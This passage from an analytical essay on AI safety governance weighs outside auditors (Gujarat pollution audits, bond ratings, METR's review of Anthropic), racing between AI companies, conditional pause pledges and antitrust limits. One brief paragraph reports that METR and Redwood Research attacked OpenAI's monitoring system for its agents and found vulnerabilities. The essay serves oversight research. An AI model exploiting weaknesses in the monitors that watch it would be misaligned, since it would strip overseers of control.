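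Green and Taylor's contract is the hardest to copy. It depends on a principal who can end the project at random and will keep to the agreed odds of doing so, and a company cannot credibly threaten to shut itself down at random. It also depends on a final success that everyone can see, so that the agent earns its reward only by delivering. AI safety has no such visible success, because a year without a catastrophe may mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody attacked them. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 has something like a soft deadline in January, when the company will judge whether it has made enough progress on safety, but no outsider can put the project on probation if the company decides it has not.

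Some of the money-based remedies can work inside a company. The board and the chief executive decide which teams get computing power, so they can act as funders for their own staff. In Laux's model, a founder stops manipulating reports when ending the venture pays as well as continuing it. A company could apply this by promising a research team the same bonus, and a place on an equally good project, if its tests lead to a pause. That should improve the reports that reach the board and the chief executive, but it does nothing about what they then tell the public.

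Having other businesses may also make a company more willing to stop a project. The established drug companies stopped more of their drugs than the young ones did, and their managers had other drugs to turn to. An AI company whose value depends almost entirely on its next model is closer to the young drug companies. A large cash reserve could make it less selective about which projects it continues, because it does not have to convince anyone else. But cash also makes a pause easier to afford, so its overall effect is uncertain.

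Even a funder who can withhold money may not use that power well. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, young companies developed 62.5 percent of their drugs in an alliance with another company, typically a large drug company that paid for trials in return for the right to sell the drug. Those drugs moved on to Phase II about as often as the ones the young companies developed alone.

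## Can outside auditors and evaluators correct self-reporting?

An investor who distrusts a founder's report can send someone else to check it. AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their reports too. Whether an outsider's report is more honest than the company's own depends heavily on who hires the outsider. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in western India.

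### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Many industrial plants in the state of Gujarat had to choose and pay a private environmental auditor, who measured their emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client to one who did not.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. Plants in one group kept hiring their own auditors. Each plant in the other group got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

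Under the old rules, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, when the true share was 59 percent. Even if all of those 7 percent were over the limit, so were 52 of every 93 plants that passed, or 56 percent. That is only slightly below the 59 percent for all plants, so a clean report was almost useless as evidence that a plant complied.

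The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. If that figure held for particles, the 52 false passes would fall to about 10, and a plant with a clean report would have a 20 percent chance of being over the limit. The plants also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. But they could rule out that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors, because some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones.

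Random assignment and the central pool removed auditors' reason to please the plant, but an auditor on a fixed fee could still save money by making up the numbers. The re-checks gave auditors a reason to measure carefully. Suppose an auditor would gain $1 million in future business by shading a report, and re-checkers catch one shaded report in five. The penalty for being caught then has to exceed $5 million to deter shading, and without re-checks no penalty would be large enough.

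The regulator mattered too, because it received the reports and could penalise or close a plant. A plant that lost its friendly auditor therefore had a reason to clean up.

### Who pays for a bond rating

A change in the American bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

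When S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. Once it charged issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a change in the bonds cannot easily explain this.

The study measured how generous the ratings were, not how accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. S&P may also have learned more about the issuers once they became its customers. But it raised its ratings only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit quality, a pattern that better information would not obviously have produced. S&P also had a valuable reputation, but the need to protect it was apparently not enough on its own to cancel the effect of the fees.

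### METR at Anthropic

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, a summary by Bot Mutiny (2026), describes METR's latest assessment. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly used for data analysis.

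In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

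METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It was much less sure how far the benchmark gains applied to other work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left this doubt out of its opening, which reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

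METR's second finding concerned the Risk Report that Anthropic had published in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

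Anthropic's policy also sets its threshold for automated research at a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The resemblance to Gujarat, where auditors reported plants just under the limit, is suggestive, but one number can't establish a pattern. Anthropic also gave METR the private report that revealed the gap, which a plant in Gujarat would not have done. Although 1.97 is less than 2, the estimate is too uncertain to support a yes-or-no answer. If the errors in METR's estimate of 1.9 are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. A company that reports only whether its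 best guess is above or below 2 omits this uncertainty.

METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February Risk Report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detail, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR probably would not have written this if it had feared losing Anthropic as a client.

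### What the public does not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material included forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for its conclusions.

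Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's policy also lists legal duties and personal privacy as reasons for removing information.

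The first reason is serious. If Anthropic published the methods behind its acceleration, its rivals could speed up too, and a report meant to reduce risk would increase it. But the same information is also worth a lot of money, so Anthropic would have a reason to withhold it even if it had no effect on safety. An outsider who sees only the redacted page cannot tell which motive led to a redaction. Anthropic's policy helps somewhat by requiring the formal external reviewer to judge whether its redactions strike a reasonable balance.

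Redaction also does more damage in a young science than in a settled one. Investors can rely on an accountant's one-page opinion because accountants follow published rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature. If researchers have to work out the methods first, they need to see the evidence and argue about it.

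A different omission may matter more for scaling commitments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Chip-hours are the closest thing an AI company has to a pollution reading, because a second person can recount them and should get nearly the same answer. An outsider would also need them to enforce Larsen and Dean's cap on capability research, or to see whether a company that has paused is really working on safety. The dropped check shows that an evaluator who depends on a company's permission can lose part of an audit at any time, though not that Anthropic had anything to hide.

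### Three arrangements compared with the experiment

Outside checks on AI companies now take several forms. Anthropic's policy has an external reviewer comment on a Risk Report. Embedded evaluators, such as the METR team, work inside the company with access much like employees'. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for outside auditors at all six.

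| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the auditor's work | What the company may withhold | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Nobody, as a routine | Little, but the auditor had reason to shade the results | The regulator could act, but rarely saw a bad reading |
| Gujarat, new rules | Chance | A central pool | Independent technical staff | Little | The regulator could act |
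| Anthropic's external review | Anthropic, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic | Nobody | Almost nothing from the reviewer, more from the public | A critical report, which Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish |
| METR as embedded evaluator | Anthropic | METR takes no payment | METR's own colleagues | Any non-public information, in what METR publishes | A critical report |
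| White House Accord | Each company | Each company, which hires the auditor | No re-checks announced | No limits announced | A board committee must see that the company fixes the problem |

Anthropic's rules for external review are strict in some ways. A reviewer must be an expert in testing for dangerous abilities, and neither the reviewer nor their managers may have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers see the Risk Report with only legally required redactions. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish any criticism. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

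The weak points are when the review is compulsory and when it arrives. Anthropic must commission one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. Without such a request, it must do so only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that an outsider could not judge its conclusion. The company's officers, its board or the Trust decide whether it does. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than 2, so its report did not by itself make a review compulsory, and METR did one as part of its wider assessment. Unless the Trust stepped in, the company's own estimate of the most disputed number therefore determined whether anyone had to check that number. (Anthropic has since declared the threshold met, as a later section describes.)

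The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board. The reviewer receives the report within a week of when the board does and has 30 days to comment, so the comments normally arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic plans to work towards finishing the review before the board considers the report.

Delay matters more when progress is fast. METR's review of the August report came out 113 days after 15 July, the date of the models it discussed. At the doubled pace in the policy's example, effective compute grows almost fourfold in 113 days, which is about enough to have required a new round of tests under Anthropic's 2023 policy.

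Embedded evaluators can shorten that delay because they are already inside the company. Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, and is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its independence rule bars evaluators from holding equity in the company, but does not address other incentives. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. The problem will probably recur, since AI companies want to hire the people best able to evaluate them.

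METR is at least not tied to a single company. It also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, so it would lose less by offending one of them than an auditor with a single client would. It would lose more if they all reacted the same way.

### The Accord and its deadlines

The Accord covers more companies than Anthropic's arrangements but commits them to less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The Accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies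 should police themselves.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported the dates the White House announced on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January.

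An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against, and each company may write its own standard, including one that is easy to pass. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no set date for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that there are no clear penalties for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor.

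The Accord is close to Gujarat's old system in who chooses the auditor and who pays, the two features that Gujarat changed first. It still has some use, because six companies will have to give an outsider at least some access, and a board that receives a bad report cannot later claim it did not know. A large audit firm also has other clients and a reputation it could lose. But the bond ratings suggest that concern for reputation does not fully prevent the paying party from influencing an auditor.

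### What could be copied from Gujarat

The companies could pay into a common fund, which a government agency or an independent body would use to hire and assign evaluators. An auditor's income would then not depend on any one company's approval. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few are qualified. With only three or four to choose from, each company would soon get the same ones again, and some would have to recuse themselves because they had worked for the company or had a job offer from it.

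A second team could re-check some claims but not others. It can recount chip-hours, rerun a benchmark, or attack the monitoring system. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, attacked the system that monitors the company's own AI agents and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this, so the patches would be a natural thing to re-check.

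An engineer can check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but no one can check a judgement about the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe in this way. Analyses of the same data can also disagree, and METR's own gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9. A bonus for matching a second evaluator's judgement would therefore reward evaluators for thinking alike. It would be better to pay for accuracy only where someone can establish the correct answer.

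An audit also has to cover both halves of an if-then commitment, the model's abilities and the company's safeguards. In the last section's example, error rates of 30 percent on each made the gate lose about $6.5 billion per model. Suppose outside checks could cut both errors by 80 percent, as the new rules cut false reports in Gujarat. The share of unsafe models that got through would fall from 51 to about 12 percent, and the gate would gain about $12 billion per model. If the checks cut only one error, 34 percent would get through and the gain would be about $1.6 billion. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn was mainly about abilities, and the Accord calls for auditors to assess whether controls work, so a company would need both kinds of check.

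All of this assumes that someone acts on what the auditor finds. In Gujarat the regulator could read the full report and close the plant. METR could read most of the evidence at Anthropic but could not stop anything, and the public could do neither. Secrecy would be less of a problem if the full evidence went to a body with the power to halt training, even if nobody else saw it. Anthropic's policy describes a similar arrangement as the best one, with third parties governing all the relevant developers and deciding which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei has asked for a federal law requiring auditing and embedded evaluators. Until there is one, an outside evaluator's main power is to embarrass the company, which works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

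## How do rivals change the value of a conditional pause?

A board that believes its auditor's warning may still go ahead because it expects a competitor to build a similar model anyway. The earlier calculations on waiting left this out by assuming that a company could pause for a year and find the opportunity still there.

Steven Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) shows how competitors reduce the value of waiting. Several firms can each add capacity in an uncertain market, and each addition lowers the price for all of them. A firm that waits for better news may find that others have already built. If demand falls by 1.5 percent when the price rises by 1 percent, a firm alone in the market waits until an extra unit of capacity is worth three times its cost. With two firms the threshold falls to 1.5 times, and with ten to about 1.07 times, so each firm invests almost as soon as it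 expects any profit.

Competition can also make firms wait longer. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002), Helen Weeds considers two firms that could start research towards the same patent, which only one can win. If either starts, the other may follow, and the race would wipe out much of the gain. Each firm may therefore hold back to avoid setting off a race, and both can wait longer than a single firm would. AI companies are already racing, so this fear can hardly restrain them now, but it could after a joint pause, when the first company to resume would restart the race.

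### A rival in the scaling example

In the scaling example, going ahead now is worth 50, and waiting a year for a perfect test is worth 76.5. Suppose there is a chance *p* that a rival launches during that year and takes the whole prize. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *p*) × 76.5

which falls below 50 when *p* is more than about 35 percent.

The rival may also cause the disaster. If its untested model has the same 10 percent chance of costing everyone 400, the company expects to lose 40 whenever the rival goes first. Waiting is then worth

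(1 − *p*) × 76.5 − 40*p*

and the limit falls to about 23 percent. This lower limit assumes that the company can prevent the rival's launch by going first. If the rival would launch its own model regardless, the company faces that danger whether it waits or not, and the limit returns to roughly 35 percent.

The public's position is different because the public still benefits if a rival launches a safe model. The table shows how likely the rival's launch must be before waiting becomes a mistake.

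| If the rival goes first | Value of that outcome | Limit with a perfect test | Limit with a test that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company loses the prize | 0 | 35% | 16% |
| The company loses the prize and shares a 10% chance of disaster | −40 | 23% | 10% |
| The public gets a model with a 10% chance of disaster | 50 | None: waiting is always better | None: waiting is always better |
| The public gets a model with a 20% chance of disaster | 0 | 35% | 16% |
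| The public gets a model with a 30% chance of disaster | −50 | 21% | 9% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than the company, waiting at worst leaves the public where it would have been without the pause. A company that says it must keep going for the public's sake therefore has to argue that its rival is more dangerous, since the company's fear of losing customers doesn't give the public a reason to want it to continue. The rival might be more careless, or it might be a government that would misuse the technology, in which case even the rival's success would be worth less to the public.

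### Why companies race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a given ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds another team's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

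With two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader can afford a safety level of

lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's AI has only a 20 percent chance of being safe. If the leader took more precautions than that, the follower would cut its own and overtake, since it has nothing to lose. With enmity at 0.4, the follower would put up with losing to a fairly safe AI, and the leader's chance of success rises to 50 percent. Extra teams also increase the danger. So does information, because teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

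*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, adds the structure of the industry to the analysis. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the result, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed. When a company has a small share of the race, extra speed mostly takes the prize from others. Suppose a company's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to the share of its budget that it spent on safety. Two equal companies would each spend a third of their budgets on speed, and five would each spend 44 percent. The chance of disaster would rise from 33 to 44 percent, although the industry's total budget had not changed.

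*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates this contest motive from impatience and from a company's disregard for harm to others. The distinction matters for policy because liability could make a company take more of that harm into account, but the company would still want to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a very large disaster would not deter companies from going first if it would harm them just as much when a rival caused it. In the example, going first is worth 50 to a company and letting an equally dangerous rival go first is worth −40. The difference is 90, the value of the prize times the chance of success, and it would still be 90 if the harm from the disaster were 4,000 instead of 400. But this comparison assumes that somebody will certainly launch. A larger disaster is a reason to hold back if doing so can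 persuade the rival to hold back too.

### When companies can respond to each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that watch each other and decide when to stop development for good. Suppose each month of development raises a company's profits by 3 percent and lowers its rival's by 2 percent, so each gains 1 percent if both continue. The monthly risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits grows as the technology advances.

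When the hazard is below 1 percent, both companies gain by continuing. Between 1 and 3 percent, they would be better off if both stopped, but each would gain by continuing alone. Above 3 percent, a company wants to stop if its rival does. If the rival continues, stopping costs the company profits without reducing the danger, which comes from whichever model is most advanced.

If each company can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop when the hazard reaches 3 percent, later than the 1 percent at which they would have stopped together under a binding agreement. If news of a stop travels slowly, it is also possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. If each thinks it likely enough that the other would never stop, no better outcome is possible. Faster news can do harm at first, because a company may be tempted to let its rival stop first and follow only after confirming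 the stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which companies can slow down, pause and resume as often as they like. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger arises only when the best AI gets ahead of it. Suppose safety research can keep up with AI development at half of full speed. With the same profit figures, racing adds 0.5 percent a month to both companies' profit growth, so both are better off keeping pace with safety research once the hazard of racing exceeds 0.5 percent a month.

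Whether rival companies pace themselves depends on the level of danger. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high risk, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research and more patient companies favour pacing, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide what their internal models can do until release, because one can build a larger lead before the other reacts.

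In this model, a pause by the leading company does not immediately slow everyone, because the follower keeps racing until it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same problem, as its title indicates.

The models differ on the effect of information about rivals because they give companies different choices. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, each team chooses its precautions once, so knowing about a rival only helps it decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can respond to a rival's restraint with its own, but only if it can see that restraint. The real AI race is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's models in this respect, but nobody knows which level of risk it is in. The companies in those models care only about profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that a company that counted some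 of the public's losses would find it easier to slow down.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A company can write this kind of response into its safety policy. Anthropic's policy has an appendix on competitors that covers three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the policy's automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What it promises |
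|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay until its own overall protection is at least as good as theirs |
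| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic promises to delay when it has a clear lead or careful competitors, which is when it would lose least by delaying. A company with a clear lead faces little chance that a rival will launch during its pause, and a company with careful competitors has less reason to worry about what they launch. In a close race with a careless competitor, Anthropic promises only to consider pausing. That is probably the most dangerous situation, but it is also the one in which a company has the most to lose by stopping alone.

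The need for evidence is a further obstacle. Suppose there are four relevant competitors, and Anthropic has an 80 percent chance of finding strong evidence that each one is careful. If these chances are independent, the chance of finding such evidence for all four is only 41 percent (0.8⁴). A single secretive company could prevent the clause from applying even if that company were perfectly safe. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies.

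Two companies might each promise to be careful once they have strong evidence that the other is. They would both keep this promise whether both were careful or both were careless. Such promises can help careful companies stay careful, but they give no company a reason to go first. Companies could solve this by agreeing on a start date, or by letting evaluators into each other's laboratories and industry partners quickly enough to confirm that everyone has begun. Each could also pause by default unless it has strong evidence that a rival is still racing. A company would then pause when the evidence was unclear, at the risk of losing ground to a rival that hid its work well.

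OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

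Rivals can make a pause less valuable for some dangers. If criminals can already get detailed help with an attack from one company's model, a second company may prevent little harm by refusing the same request. Rivals reduce the value of a pause much less when the model itself could cause the disaster. If two models each have an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the combined chance is 19 percent, so the second adds almost as much danger as the first. If five companies each add an independent 2 percent risk, the total is nearly 10 percent, although each can truthfully say that its own share is small.

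The requirement to stay more protective than the careless competitor stops companies from lowering their safeguards to its level, but it still leaves room for large cuts. If a careless company blocks 20 percent of dangerous requests and three careful ones block 95 percent, all three could drop to 25 percent and still be more protective. Whether they may do so depends on each company's own estimate of the added harm, and each stands to gain from a low estimate.

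Anthropic has a procedural check on the same argument. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to risks that other developers create, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to promote regulation. The report must also acknowledge when Anthropic's own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to relax its commitments quietly, but they do not forbid it.

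Competition can also raise standards. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a safety practice. He writes that after a few have said so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This gives a company a reason to go first, which the conditional clauses do not. But his evidence is his own experience, and the effect is likely to be stronger for practices that are easy to copy than for a long pause. He also concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

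The same influence could spread weaker promises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomes the policy's new reports but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises that a company will not keep.

### How long could one country slow down?

If all American companies slowed down together, they would still have foreign rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible, not necessarily in that order. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give safety work more time without sacrificing the American lead in AI.

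Lifland reads him as implying, though not saying explicitly, that a domestic slowdown is probably enough to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. He would have American companies resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

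A country that slows alone can delay its progress only by as much as its lead before rivals draw level, and by less if it wants to keep some of that lead. A US Commerce Department analysis found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). If American companies halved their speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would last 16 months, and American AI would end up eight months behind its old schedule. At a quarter of full speed, the lead would run out sooner, but the delay would still be eight months.

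The limit is looser if rivals partly depend on American progress. *America First*, an openly speculative essay, suggests that pacing American companies would also slow open models from the rest of the world. Let *f* be the share of an American slowdown that passes through to rivals. The possible delay is then

lead / (1 − *f*)

If half of the slowdown passes through to rivals, an eight-month lead gives 16 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. A five-year delay would require 87 percent to pass through, which seems unlikely for a country with large AI companies of its own. Much of the dispute between Amodei and Lifland is therefore about how much time safety research needs.

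*America First* adds that companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. That might preserve the American lead, but it would do little to reduce the danger from powerful models inside the companies.

Extending the lead is another way to gain time. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. China's response shows that this is hard to combine with an agreement. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry condemned the essay within days. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in May that the two countries could set up a safety protocol only because the United States was ahead. Both could be right, since China could have a reason to negotiate because it is behind and still distrust efforts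 to keep it there.

Carlsmith sees leverage in frontier AI's reliance on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. But he worries that international restraint could concentrate power over AI or unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends preparing for a slowdown without yet committing to one. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and ways to verify compliance, which it says would create "option value". The term fits because verification methods take time to develop, and a government without them cannot choose a verified pause later, however strong the evidence of danger becomes.

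### May competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law generally lets a company slow down on its own, but restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they offer customers. An agreement to pause can look like one of these, even if its purpose is safety. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support.

Public statements could carry some of the same risk. If the heads of several companies each say they would slow down if the others did, a customer might argue in court that the statements amount to an agreement. Even the possibility of such a suit may make companies more careful about making these promises in public.

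The government could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or regulators could publish guidance on what companies may discuss. But companies with an exemption could use a safety agreement to protect their profits from newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would do the same.

Their results also suggest when permission to talk would help. At intermediate risk, where racing and pacing are both stable, companies might need only to assure each other that they will slow down, and guidance that allowed them to share test results and agree on a start date could be enough. At low risk, each company would gain by breaking the agreement, so an exemption without enforcement would achieve little. The public might still want a slowdown in that case, because it bears losses that the companies ignore. A law that limited every company's pace would deal with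 both problems, since the companies would not need to agree or trust each other to comply, but it would not bind their foreign rivals.

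## Are the commitments kept when their conditions are met?

Until a law limits every company's pace, each AI company has to hold itself to its own promises, which is hard even for people who mean to keep them. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of a flood plain. A government wants nobody to live there, so it announces that it will never build a dam to protect houses. Suppose houses on the plain would be worth 30 more to their owners than houses elsewhere, floods would destroy 80 worth of property, and a dam costs 50. Once the houses are built, spending 50 on a dam prevents 80 in damage, so a sensible government builds it. The owners foresee this and move in. Society gains 30 from the houses but spends 50 on the dam, leaving it 20 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

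Economists call this time inconsistency. The government's aims stay the same and each of its choices is sensible, but once the houses are built, it takes them as given. It would have done better under a rule it could not break than with the freedom to choose what is best at the time.

### Why the exception looks best on the day

A promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion in staff time and computing power to finish its safeguards before a model crosses a capability threshold. If the safeguards are late, pausing costs $4 billion and going ahead leads to an expected $2 billion in losses from accidents, so going ahead is cheaper. But the managers who would have to give up staff and computers for the safeguards answer for their own deadlines, not for accidents. They will give up those resources only if they believe that late safeguards mean a pause. A company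 certain to keep its promise therefore spends $1 billion, while one that decides case by case expects to lose $2 billion.

If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, society as a whole expects to lose $20 billion when the company goes ahead, so pausing is the right choice for the public even when the time to pause comes. A company may therefore break its promise because it gives in to an exception it would have ruled out in advance, or because it never shared the public's interest in pausing. Stronger self-discipline helps only with the first problem.

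Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin's *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) describes a similar problem in lending. Suppose a slow project needs 1 at the start and another 1 later, and then returns 1.5. A lender who knew it was slow would refuse it. But a lender who has already spent the first 1 will pay another 1, because doing so brings in 1.5. Founders who expect this have no reason not to seek funding for slow projects.

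One solution is to split the funding among several lenders. If the original lender has to bring in a second one to finish the project, it must share the gains, so it has less reason to supervise the work. If this lowers the return to 0.9, nobody will pay the second instalment, and founders with slow projects stay away. But some slow projects worth finishing also go unfunded. A cash-rich AI company is closer to the single lender, because it can pay to finish a model with late safeguards without asking anyone else.

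A contract could try to prevent this by stating exactly when a project may continue. In *Venture Capital Finance*, Rafael Repullo and Javier Suarez (2003) consider the case where the founder and the investor may both know how good the prospects are but a court cannot verify them, so the two renegotiate when the time comes. In venture finance, each side can refuse new terms that leave it worse off than the old ones. Whether an AI company has "adequate safeguards" is just as hard for a court to verify, but the public has no say when the company revises its own policy.

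Some changes to a promise are sensible because people learn things after they make it. Under time inconsistency, however, the company would be tempted to change course even if it had learned nothing new.

### How Anthropic's pledge changed

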